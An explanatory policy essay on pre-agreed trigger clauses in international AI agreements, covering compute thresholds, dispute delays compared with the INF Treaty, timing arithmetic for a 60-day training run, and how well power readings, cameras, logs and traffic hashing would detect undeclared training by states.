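# Pre-agreed triggers and automatic obligations in international AI agreements

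## What a trigger clause is and which delays it removes

A trigger clause is a part of an international agreement that specifies what a state must do if a particular warning sign appears. The state may have to hand over records, let inspectors in, or pause an activity. The duty begins as soon as the sign appears, without waiting for a finding that the state violated the agreement or for a further political decision. Researchers in arms control and AI policy have proposed such clauses for agreements that would limit how states develop powerful AI systems, but no AI agreement in force appears to contain one.

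Most of the proposals rely on measuring the computation used to train AI systems. A training run is a long calculation that adjusts an AI system's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A large run needs thousands of AI chips, processors built for this kind of arithmetic, housed in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Training compute is the total number of operations in a run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is a rough guide to how capable the finished system will be, so negotiators can use it to set limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines a compute threshold as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would forbid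 training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

Under such an agreement, states report their large data centres and what they use them for. Each reported data centre is called a declared site. The reports go to a technical secretariat, the agreement's own expert staff, who also run inspections. Verification means checking the reports against what is really happening. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into checking that a state's declared work follows the rules and checking that the state is doing no undeclared large-scale work, at either hidden or declared sites.

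### The course of an ordinary dispute

In a hypothetical case, two rival states, A and B, have signed an agreement with a compute threshold. B reports that one of its declared data centres runs existing AI models for customers, which should draw about 40 megawatts. One night the power meter climbs to 70 megawatts and stays there, which may mean the data centre is doing hidden work.

The extra 30 megawatts may be feeding an undeclared training run or a climate simulation that somebody forgot to report, or the meter may be faulty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) states that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and that no published study gives a false-positive rate for the method. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect it to be difficult to classify what chips are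 doing from their power use when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive. The reading is therefore only an anomaly, meaning an observation that does not fit what a state has declared or what the agreement allows, and that may have an innocent cause.

Without a trigger clause, A has to take this reading through eight stages. The first is detection, over which B has a good deal of control because the meter stands on B's territory and B's operator maintains it. A's government then analyses the reading and decides whether to raise the matter, and both stages can take years. One example is the dispute over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, a 1987 ban on American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), American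 officials saw Russian activity that worried them as early as 2008, began to mention it to members of Congress in late 2011, raised it with Russia in 2013 and announced a formal finding in July 2014.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* offers two guesses about why the United States took so long to declare a violation. The intelligence agencies may have disagreed for a long time about what the missile could do, or the early flights may have stayed inside the limit and only a later one crossed it. A third explanation, which fits the later account in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, is that neither of two sets of tests looked like a breach until analysts put them together. By that account, Russia flew the missile far beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for missiles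 not meant for basing on land, and less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The analysts' findings did not settle the matter, because policy officials across the government make the compliance determination, according to Coats, who headed the American intelligence agencies. Those officials had other business with Moscow to weigh. In 2014 the Los Angeles Times reported, in *U.S. accuses Russia of violating 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles*, that the administration had debated for months whether to declare a violation while some in Congress accused it of delaying.

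In the invented case, A might hesitate for similar reasons. It may have a trade deal pending with B, or it may have learned of the extra power from an informant rather than the meter and fear exposing them.

Once A does speak up, B can cause further delay by giving an empty reply to A's request for clarification. Coats described Russia's answers over five years as denials, counter-accusations, and demands for more information meant to reveal how the Americans had found out. Russia did not acknowledge that the missile existed until the United States had published its designation. This is the American account, and Russia repeatedly denied that it had broken the treaty. But this stage is so unproductive because a state worried about its secrets could give the same answers as a state with something to hide.

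The matter then goes to a council of member states. Scher and colleagues wanted this process to be fast, so their draft gives the suspected state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. If the council calls for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site modelled on the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the state must open the site within 24 hours. But the draft sets no deadline for the council's own debate between the clarification and the call for an inspection. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and a challenge inspection needs consensus, so either of them could block an inspection of its own data centre.

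The two sides can then argue over access. In the same draft, the inspected state has to approve the inspectors, so B can object to individual names. B will also want managed access, meaning rules that allow it to shield secrets while still showing inspectors what they need to see, and the two sides can argue over what is a secret and what inspectors need to see. After the visit, the matter returns to the council for a compliance finding, a formal judgement that B has or has not broken the agreement. The final step is the response, which every government that trades with B or depends on it has a reason to delay. In the INF case, the treaty's commission met over the missile in November 2016, without progress, and again in December 2017. The White House counted nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings before the United States gave up on the treaty, which lapsed in August 2019.

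A missile programme lasts for years, so a dispute that lasts for years may still be of some use. Training runs are much shorter. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that monitors who detect a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provide information but no warning. Better sensors do not help much if other steps cause the delay. Baker and colleagues observe that making verification a few hours faster may not be a priority where clarification and political deliberation take days.

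### What the clause consists of

A trigger clause has three parts: an anomaly, an obligation and a deadline. For the data centre it might read:

> If metered power at a declared site exceeds the power explained by declared work by more than a set margin, for longer than a set period, the state concerned shall deliver the site's job records for that period to the technical secretariat within 48 hours.

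An anomaly becomes a trigger once negotiators have written it into the clause in this way. The wording must let the secretariat tell whether the trigger has been met by comparing a reading with a number. If somebody must first judge whether the reading is "serious" or "suspicious", that judgment reopens the debate the clause was meant to avoid. Scher and colleagues' article on chip use comes close to a trigger, since it requires a state to power down its AI hardware if the technical body concludes that it cannot verify what the hardware is doing. Yet this depends on the body's assessment, and any member of the council may veto the body's decisions.

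The table sets the eight stages beside what such a clause would change.

| Stage | Who can delay it in an ordinary dispute | With a trigger clause |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | B's operator; B, by concealment | No change |
| Internal analysis | A's agencies, if they disagree | The secretariat compares a reading with an agreed figure |
| Decision to raise it | A's leaders | Falls away |
| Clarification | B | B owes specified data by a fixed date |
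| Council debate | Any member with a veto, possibly B | Falls away for the obligations in the clause, unless the agreement lets the council block them |
| Access | B, over inspectors and secrets | A deadline applies if the clause covers inspection; the details can still cause a quarrel |
| Finding | The council | No change |
| Response | All governments | No change, though a halt may already be in effect |

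A trigger clause saves time in the middle of a dispute, after someone notices a possible breach and before governments decide whether to punish a proven one. It does not help find a hidden data centre or make governments more willing to punish. It also works best with evidence that both sides can see. In the INF case, the American evidence came largely from intelligence that Washington did not want to explain, and it is hard to write a trigger around evidence that one party must keep secret. Readings from a power meter that both states have agreed to install avoid this problem.

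### From data to inspection to halt

The automatic obligation is what the state must do once the trigger is met. It can take one of three forms, which place very different burdens on the state.

Handing over data would burden B the least. B's operator would produce records of which jobs ran on which chips. Some of this information is commercially sensitive, but negotiators can tightly limit what is disclosed. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a monitoring system in which operators disclose only information that the parties agreed on beforehand, and confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form.

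An inspection is riskier for the inspected state, because inspectors see things they did not come to see. Daley notes that someone monitoring a training cluster could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national-security work. A similar problem arose in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so some anomalies would have required an inspection. Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. The talks failed, though this was not the only point in dispute, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

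The most expensive obligation is a temporary halt, which stops a specified activity for a limited time while the parties examine the doubt. For B this could mean interrupting one job or switching off a data centre with paying customers. Baker and colleagues order the possible responses to ambiguous evidence in much the same way, from requests for clarification through closer investigation to what they call precautionary pauses, which they reserve for extreme cases because of the economic cost. In their scheme the verifier decides when to move up a step, whereas a trigger clause would fix some of those steps in advance.

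### Why nobody has to accuse anybody

The obligation follows from the meter reading and implies nothing about guilt, which is the main political attraction of a trigger clause. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) argues from the history of arms control inspections that states tend not to demand a formal challenge inspection when a great power backs the suspected violator. It proposes automatic triggers based on computing anomalies so that verification no longer depends on a state being willing to make an accusation. In the invented case, A doesn't have to accuse B of cheating, and B can send its records without conceding anything.

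A clause that applies without proof of wrongdoing will sometimes apply to a state that has done nothing wrong, and each government knows when it signs that this state may be its own. B's negotiators will ask what they would lose under the clause if a cooling system failed and the meter jumped. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which the openness that a state needs to prove its compliance is believed to make it less secure. An innocent state has to be able to bear the obligation despite that risk. If it cannot, it will either stay out of the agreement or refuse to comply when the clause is triggered, and once innocent states refuse as readily as guilty ones, the others can learn very little from a refusal. This is a reason to require data first, and to reserve inspections and halts for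 cases where the evidence is stronger or the first doubt has not been cleared up.

The triggers discussed so far signal a possible breach. Capability triggers depend instead on what an AI system can do. B may have declared a training run, obtained approval and stayed under every threshold, and the model may still turn out to have dangerous abilities. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body pause a run in that situation. The power reading raises a question about B's conduct that records can answer, but after a capability trigger the parties have to decide whether it is safe to continue, even if B has complied fully. A drafter who puts both kinds of trigger into one clause will have trouble specifying what ends the obligation.

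Even for the simpler family, the choice between judgement and a fixed rule is hard. Officials who can use their judgement can recognise a broken meter and take no further action, but they can also fail to act on a real warning for years, or excuse an ally. A fixed rule avoids such delay and favouritism, but a broken meter sets it off just as a secret training run would. When a trigger is met without a breach, it is a false alarm, and somebody has to bear the consequences. Both sides can also exploit a rule. If B knows the exact margin, it can spread a forbidden run over more weeks to keep the meter reading just below it. A can press for a margin so narrow that ordinary fluctuations open B's data centre to A's inspectors several times a year.

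## Working out how much time a trigger can save

Whether a state should accept those risks depends on how much time the clause would save. A drafter can estimate this roughly with simple arithmetic, using an agreement that has deadlines but no trigger clause as the baseline. The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the obvious choice because it is the fullest published text of an AI agreement and sets most of its dispute deadlines in hours or days.

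### The deadlines in the 2025 draft

Under Article XI, any party may raise a concern about another, even if the situation is only ambiguous. The complaining state sends its concern to the suspected state, the council and the head of the technical body. The suspected state then faces the 36-hour and five-day deadlines described earlier. If the answer does not settle the matter, the complaining state can turn to the council, which may ask the technical body to gather more documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. The complaining state can also ask for a challenge inspection.

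Article X covers challenge inspections. A request must rest on credible information about dangerous AI activities. The inspected state has 24 hours to open the site, and during that time officials from another party may watch it and inspect any people or vehicles that leave. The requesting state must approve the inspectors too, but the two sides can draw on lists of approved names kept by the technical body. One party's territory can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year, and changing that number requires a consensus of the council.

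Another article makes the ambitious-sounding 24-hour deadline for access more realistic by requiring that inspectors can physically reach clusters of AI chips. The suggested standard is no more than 12 hours' travel from an airport with scheduled international flights.

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for working in hours and days. The first is that digital developments spread quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention, their model for the clarification procedure, allows up to ten days for a reply. They halved this, and add that even five days may be too long. The second reason is that states might attack while they wait. As a last resort, the draft allows a state to take "protective actions" against a project that appears to be aimed at superintelligence, including cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. They hope a fast enough process will persuade states to wait for a ruling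 first. A slow procedure could therefore do harm even when nobody has cheated, for example if a nervous rival attacks a data centre that was only running a climate simulation.

### The step without a deadline

Every step before an inspection has a deadline except the council's debate. Under Article III, every "proactive" decision of the council needs consensus, so a member can block an inspection by withholding agreement, without having to argue against it. The United States and China can each protect their friends' sites this way as well as their own.

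An earlier draft of the text had a milder form of this problem. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same deadlines for replies and access. But its council has 15 members, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, and a majority can approve an inspection or change the cap of 20 inspections a year. No state can block an inspection alone, though a suspected state could still do so with enough support on the council.

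The earlier version also limits how long the council can seek consensus when the head of the secretariat proposes changes to technical definitions or safeguards. If the council has not reached consensus after 24 hours, it votes. This rule appears to apply only to those changes, but a drafter who wanted to keep a council vote on inspections could copy it, and the council step would then take about a day.

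Some duties in the 2025 draft bypass the council. A party that discovers a training run above the permitted size must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. This is close to an automatic obligation, but it has no deadline and applies only once somebody knows that the run is too large, which is the point in doubt in most disputes.

### The calculation for a 60-day run

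Suppose that B starts a prohibited training run that will last 60 days, and that the first anomaly appears on the first day. The question is how much of the run B will have completed by the time inspectors can enter the site. For the ordinary procedure, the answer is

share of the run completed = (days for clarification + days in the council + days for access) ÷ length of the run.

Suppose the trigger clause requires B to hand over its records within 24 hours of the anomaly and, if the records do not explain it, to admit inspectors within another 24 hours.

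| Route | Days | Share of a 60-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 draft, council agrees at once | 5 + 0 + 1 = 6 | 10% |
| 2025 draft, council takes 30 days | 5 + 30 + 1 = 36 | 60% |
| Trigger clause, data and then access | 1 + 1 = 2 | about 3% |

If the council takes *k* days, the trigger saves *k* + 4 days. Four of those days come from tighter deadlines for the suspected state, and the rest come from removing the council from the procedure. When the council is slow, removing it therefore saves more time than tightening the deadlines. A clause that gave B five days to produce its records and one more to admit inspectors would take as long as the draft does when the council decides immediately, but it would still save 30 days if the council took 30. The sample clause for B's data centre allowed 48 hours for the records, which would bring the total to three days, or 5% of the run.

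The 30 days in the council are an assumption. For comparison, an emergency change to a threshold under the draft stands for 30 days before it needs the council's approval. Real councils can be much slower. About 13 months passed between the INF Treaty commission's two meetings on the Russian missile.

The 60 days are also an assumption, though a fairly typical one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public dataset of AI models, lists seven models trained with between 1 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations, just above the limit in the draft. Their training took between 14 and 180 days, with a median of 48. Google's PaLM took 64. Some larger models took longer, including Llama 3.1 (89 days), Grok 3 (90) and GPT-4 (95).

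The share of the run that passes before inspectors get in varies a good deal across that range. On a 180-day run, it is only 20% even with the slow council. On a 14-day run, it is 14% with the trigger and 43% in the draft's best case, while with the slow council inspectors get in three weeks after the run has finished.

It is hard to say whether training runs will get longer or shorter. Epoch AI estimates that training times for the largest language models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. But unlike those developers, a state that is breaking an agreement has to worry about inspectors, so it has a reason to use more chips and finish sooner. Better algorithms would also shorten its runs. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has historically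 fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued despite the draft's restrictions on research, a year later B could reach the same capability in 20 days instead of 60 on the same chips.

Percentages also don't show how far B has gone past the limit. The draft measures computing capacity in units of one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, and its commentary estimates that 16 of them would need two years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations. If speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, 10,000 of them would reach it in about 28 hours. A 60-day run on those chips would end at roughly 5 × 10^25 operations, fifty times the limit. By the time inspectors could enter, B would be at 1.7 times the limit under the trigger clause, 5 times under the draft with a quick council, and about 31 times with a slow one. So even a very fast trigger would not keep a large data centre from exceeding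 the limit, but it would reduce the excess. That matters because developers save copies of a model during training, and B could keep whatever it had trained by then.

Two ambiguities in the draft could change these figures. It does not specify when the five days begin. If they run from the acknowledgement rather than the original notice, the draft's best case becomes seven and a half days, or 12.5% of the run. It also does not clearly require the complaining state to wait for a clarification before requesting an inspection. If the state requested one immediately and the council approved it immediately, inspectors could enter within a day, sooner than under the trigger clause. But a suspected state that sits on the council would have to consent, so this is unlikely in the cases that matter most.

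A trigger may save less time at declared sites. States that join the agreement accept continuous verification of chip use there, which may include on-site inspectors, so the technical body might already have the job records. The full saving is more likely where that monitoring is limited.

On the other hand, the calculation counts time under the draft only from when A sends its notice, so it leaves out the time A spends deciding whether to send one, which took years in the INF case. A trigger clause removes that decision. This saving could be larger than all the others, but nobody can reliably estimate it in advance.

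### The delays that remain

The calculation assumes the anomaly appears on the first day of the run, which no clause can guarantee. That may be roughly right at a metered site, since *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a statistical test on power readings that catches most disguised training runs within a day. A hidden site has no agreed meter, and *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if a state actively conceals its facilities, others cannot rule out hidden ones with the capacity of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The 60-day run described above would fit into the smallest of these, and the first anomaly might come from an informant after the run was over. If the anomaly appears on day 40, the trigger gets inspectors in on day 42, when 70% of the run is complete, compared with day 46 in the draft's best case.

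The two days in the table also allow no time for working out what the records and the inspection show. If the secretariat needs three days to go through B's records and establish that they leave the anomaly unexplained, the trigger route takes five days and loses most of its advantage over a quick council. The analysis can be slow for good reasons. Scher and Thiergart point out that a state could split a large training run across several small, harmless-looking data centres, or blur the difference between training a model and running one for customers. Inspectors at one site might then see only a fragment of the run, or a workload that resembles an ordinary service. One of the more dependable checks Scher and Thiergart discuss is to rerun part of a declared workload and compare the results, which requires suitable chips, access to the code and time. A drafter can set a deadline for the secretariat's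 analysis, but if the deadline is too short, the secretariat will report that the evidence is inconclusive.

Governments still have to respond after inspectors enter on day two, because an inspection does not itself stop the run. Under the 2025 draft, the council must first determine that a violation took place. It can then require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions. None of these steps has a deadline either, and because the council decides by consensus, a guilty member could presumably block the finding too. Unless the clause also requires a halt, B can keep training while the others argue.

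*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) provides a way to judge whether the total delay is tolerable. It models two countries that have both paused AI development, one of them ahead. If the country behind starts again in secret, the leader stays paused until it has detected this and put a response into effect, or until the agreed pause ends. The leader can restart with its lead intact only if

min(*D* + *ℓ*, *R*) < *T*,

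where *D* is the delay before detection, *ℓ* the delay in responding, *R* the time left in the pause and *T* the time the follower needs to catch up. A trigger clause shortens part of *ℓ* and leaves *D* alone. If detection takes ten months, saving a month on the response may not rescue the leader.

The catch-up time also shrinks, because both countries keep accumulating computing power during the pause. In the model's calibration, it falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. A total delay of ten months would be acceptable on the day the agreement begins but too long a year later, if the pause still had that long to run. The 34 days that the trigger saves in the slow-council case are about 9% of the catch-up time at the start and nearly 20% after two years. Because deadlines that are adequate at signing can later become too long, the paper recommends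 that a long agreement tie its response standard to the date, schedule an earlier restart or add other safeguards.

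## Choosing the anomalies that set off the clause

A trigger saves that time only if the negotiators choose an anomaly that appears early and nobody can argue about. B's power reading is one candidate. Depending on the monitoring the agreement provides for, the secretariat might also find chips missing from an inventory, a broken seal, a camera that has stopped recording, a gap in the log of the chips' activity, or unexplained traffic between two data centres. It might repeat part of a declared training run and get a different result. States may also hear of a possible breach from satellite images or a whistleblower.

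A good trigger has to pass five tests.

- Both sides can observe it. If only A has the evidence, B can deny that anything happened.
- It needs no judgement, only a comparison with a number or a yes-or-no answer.
- It has a close link to a breach. An anomaly that turns up every week in honest data centres produces a lot of inspections and very little knowledge.
- An outsider cannot easily cause it. Otherwise a rival could use the clause to get inspectors into B's buildings.
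- Measuring it reveals little else. B will not accept a sensor that also lets A copy its models or find its military work.

The table applies these tests to the eight candidates. It assumes that the instruments both states agreed on are in place and working.

| Anomaly | Both sides see it | No judgement | Link to a breach | Hard for outsiders to cause | Reveals little else | Value as a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
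| Chips missing from an inventory | Yes, at each count | Yes | Close | Mostly | Mostly | High |
| Broken seal or dark camera | Yes | Yes | Breaks a monitoring rule | Partly | Yes | High |
| Gap in a usage log | Yes | Yes | Breaks a monitoring rule | Mostly | Yes | High |
| Power out of line with declared work | Yes | Once the margin is fixed | Loose | Mostly | Mostly | Medium |
| Unexplained traffic between sites | Yes | With a fixed cap | Fairly close | Partly | If only fingerprints of the data leave the site | Medium |
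| Failed re-check of a declared run | In a facility both trust | Once the tolerance is fixed | Very close | Yes | Only in such a facility | High, once the facility exists |
| Satellite signs of an undeclared site | Often one side only | No | Loose | Yes | No, it shows what the satellite can see | Low |
| Whistleblower report | No | No | Varies | No | No, it may expose the source | Low |

### Breaches of the monitoring rules

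Suppose B has agreed to keep a camera running on the door of its chip hall, and the camera sends no pictures for three hours. A cable may have failed, or somebody may have carried chips out. The secretariat doesn't have to decide which, because either way B has not kept the camera running as it agreed. A trigger based on power use lacks this advantage, because no rule forbids a data centre from drawing 70 megawatts. Somebody has to infer from the electricity use what the chips were doing.

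B can also install a second camera and a backup power supply, and report faults early, to avoid setting off a camera trigger. If the trigger is met anyway, B can admit to a broken camera without admitting to secret training. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation. They add that in nuclear non-proliferation, others may presume that such a refusal hides a substantive violation. A drafter need not go so far for a camera fault, which need only oblige B to hand over the records for those three hours.

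This also makes the engineering easier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that monitoring hardware should meet the standard of nuclear inspections, where tampering leaves evidence, because nobody can build a device that withstands every attack by a state. That evidence deters tampering only if it leads to consequences.

Cameras and seals can show whether chips have stayed in place, but not what they compute. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors count the chips and then set up cameras to confirm that none leave. A missing serial number is easy to write into a clause as a trigger, but records may not distinguish a chip that failed and was scrapped from one that was moved to a hidden site, so the clause should require B to keep its failed chips. Inspectors can also count chips only when they visit. Chips that report their own location would cover the time between visits,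 but anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its reports.

Logs record the chips' activity. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of its jobs and uses it to show that too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited run. A thousand chips provide 24,000 chip-hours a day, so if the register accounts for only 21,000, B must explain the other 3,000. A learns almost nothing about B's models or customers from this figure. But an operator can hide the gap by inventing entries, so someone has to test them.

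### Checking the records against the traffic

One way to check whether a data centre is complying is to record everything that enters and leaves it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on the data centre's external cables that computes a hash of all traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data change and does not reveal the data. The verifier receives the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which can repeat the computation and report whether the computation complied.

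If 0.1% of the records are false, a verifier that challenges 3,200 records at random has a 96% chance of picking at least one false one, however much traffic there is. The device is still only a design, and nobody has measured how often it would raise a false alarm.

The scheme has two possible triggers. The first is B's failure to produce data that match a hash. This trigger needs no interpretation, because B has failed to keep a record it promised to keep. The second is a different result when the computation is repeated on data B has produced. This is more closely linked to a breach, but the test is less exact because AI computations do not always give identical results on identical inputs. The agreement would have to state how much difference is acceptable. It would also need a computing facility that both states trust, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult to achieve.

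Traffic between sites matters because B could split a prohibited run across several of them. Deciding whether traffic is "unexplained" takes judgement, but Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit that would remove most of the need for it. Groups of chips would have fast connections among themselves but only slow links to the outside, with enough capacity for text answers to customers but too little for the data that chips exchange in training. Traffic above the cap would break a rule. Inspectors would still have to make sure that no other cables leave the building. The device that Cankaya and colleagues describe is meant to make it hard to get results out of the data centre. It does not stop secret work inside, and customers' free-form requests could still carry hidden messages in.

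### How well power readings identify training

Researchers have tested power readings much more thoroughly than the other candidates, mostly in the past six months. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) listed signs an inspector might use to recognise a very large training run, including the number of chips, steady use near peak speed and communication patterns. Several studies have since reported error rates for sensors at different distances from the chip.

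Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier to detect training from nine readings from sensors inside the chips, including power, temperature and memory use. They logged these once a second over 1,404 runs of training, inference (using a finished model to answer requests) and other computing on nine models of Nvidia chip. The classifier labelled 98.2% of half-minute recordings correctly and mistook about 3% of the non-training recordings for training. Over five rounds, they invented disguises for training and retrained the classifier against them. It caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training that ran on several chips at once. But it caught only 43 to 87% when the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier and used a trick the new version had not been trained on. These results assume that the operator cannot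 falsify the readings, so a state would first have to fit its chips with protected counters.

An external probe avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. Training differed from the rest mainly at the moment when the chip updates the model's parameters. They tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69%. The most successful mixed long stretches of inference with brief updates to a small set of added parameters. The classifier caught only 48 to 88% of these recordings, but adding a rule that checked for the dip in power during an update raised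 the figure to at least 98%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of chip and probe but looked for anything unlike the declared work. The detector learned only from recordings of the chip reading prompts, generating answers and standing idle. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When short bursts of training alternated with ordinary service, it detected all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. It raised none during the half-hour of real service, but that period is too short to rule out a rate of six an hour.

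An alarm from this detector means only that the chip did something B had not declared. The forgotten climate simulation would set it off just as a secret training run would. This is an advantage for a trigger clause, because an agreement can require B to declare every workload, which makes any undeclared work a breach of the monitoring rules. Kimpson compares the alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation without implying a violation.

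The method depends on honest recordings of the permitted work. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows of recordings that set the alarm level. The detector then missed the best-disguised run and raised no alarms on declared work that might have warned the inspectors. The inspectors would have to watch the recording sessions, spread them over several days and test the detector regularly with training that resembles the permitted work. The secretariat also cannot simply rely on a ready-made detector. When Kimpson tried one published by Gargiulo and Kulp, it classed every window of prompt-reading as training. These results all come from a single chip and, in Kimpson's case, a very small model.

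For whole data centres, the evidence comes from simulation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes a test that looks for the rhythm of training, in which thousands of chips compute together and then slow down to exchange results, about once a second. The test found at least 96% of undisguised runs in simulated five-minute power records, with false alarms in 1% of the records that had no large run. It needs only a meter that takes two readings a second. However, servers that only read prompts, large batches of inference and the chips' own power management can all produce a similar rhythm. A battery between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the rhythm of a real run.

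The sample clause for B's data centre uses a cruder measure, the amount of power it draws. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much computation an operator could hide from a perfect meter. The energy needed for an operation isn't fixed, and on an Nvidia A100 chip it varied by a factor of two even when the number format stayed the same. B can therefore run its declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy it saves for something else.

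In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's maximum output in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. This is an upper bound, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that would hide at least 0.41 times that maximum. The bound fell to 0.059 when they let the verifier re-run the declared work and added their other restrictions. A clause based on power use may well catch a careless state, but without a right to re-run declared jobs, it does little to constrain a state that plans its hidden work carefully.

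### Undeclared sites and informants

An undeclared site has no agreed meter, camera or log, so states have to rely on what they can see from outside. Infrared satellite images can show the heat of a large data centre but not what its chips are doing. Harack and colleagues similarly conclude that unilateral methods in general can reveal the broad shape of a country's investment in chips or power but give no reliable knowledge of its computations. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their main verification methods.

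To turn such an image into a trigger, negotiators would need to set a threshold, such as a heat output above which a building counts as suspicious. Legitimate factories and server halls would exceed it, and B would have to open them to foreign inspectors. If the image came from A's own satellite, A might also be unwilling to show it.

Drafters worried about hidden data centres may do better to start by tracking chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for the sites, partly because few companies make the chips and partly because a state could spread its computing across many small buildings. If a shipment leaves the factory but never arrives at a declared site, the two sets of records will not match. That mismatch can appear before the hidden site begins operating, and nobody has to interpret a photograph to find it.

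Whistleblowers can know things that no instrument measures. According to Baker and colleagues, whistleblower programmes are simple and have precedents, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If a whistleblower's report could set off the clause, the secretariat would have to judge whether the informant was credible, and B might work out who it was. Such a report is more useful for deciding which records to check. If the secretariat may already challenge any record without giving a reason, it can follow up the tip without revealing that there was one.

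### The Uppsala proposal

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a wider inspection system that includes automatic triggers. The proposal came out of an April 2026 research event organised by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, and it draws on the centre's database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In that database, inspectors working for an international organisation used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states sent to each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI inspectorate should rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with visits as a backup.

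The system has three layers. The first is a global monitoring network that would collect power grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns and readings that operators volunteer. The second is on-site inspections, which would follow an anomaly or a state's request, with routine visits to the largest facilities as well. The third is the right of challenge, which computing anomalies would trigger without any state having to make an accusation.

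The argument for a clause that needs no accuser is convincing, but the proposal does not specify what should set it off instead. It names no anomaly, threshold or deadline, and leaves the calibration of the triggers and the rules on access to later work. Its data sources also differ considerably in quality. Export records could support a trigger for missing chips. Grid data would come from the monitored state's own utilities and would rarely show what the computers in a building were doing. Voluntary readings have a more basic flaw, since an operator who stops sending them has not broken any commitment. If the agreement made the readings compulsory, a failure to send them could itself set off the clause.

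### Cheaper training and more computation after training

Any trigger that measures the amount of computation becomes less effective as developers learn to do the same work with less of it. If efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, a hidden run that adds 30 megawatts today would need only 10 a year from now and about 3.3 the year after. That is 8% of the 40 megawatts B declared, and it might look like normal variation in power use. Harack and colleagues also assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that splitting a run across distant data centres will lose almost no efficiency, so the rules would have to cover small data centres too. Efficiency gains weaken a camera trigger much less, because a camera that goes dark is a breach however efficient the chips are.

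Developers also use more and more computation after the main training run. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer adjusts it to favour the ones that score well. Generating those attempts is much of the work, and it can look like ordinary service to users with occasional updates in between. This resembles the disguise that gave Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier the most trouble. A model may also solve harder problems because it gets more computing time for each answer. That involves no training, so it would not set off a trigger designed to detect training. Scher and Thiergart accept that agreements may have to cover these later stages, but they expect inference to be difficult to monitor because the verifier would have to know about every copy of a model in use.

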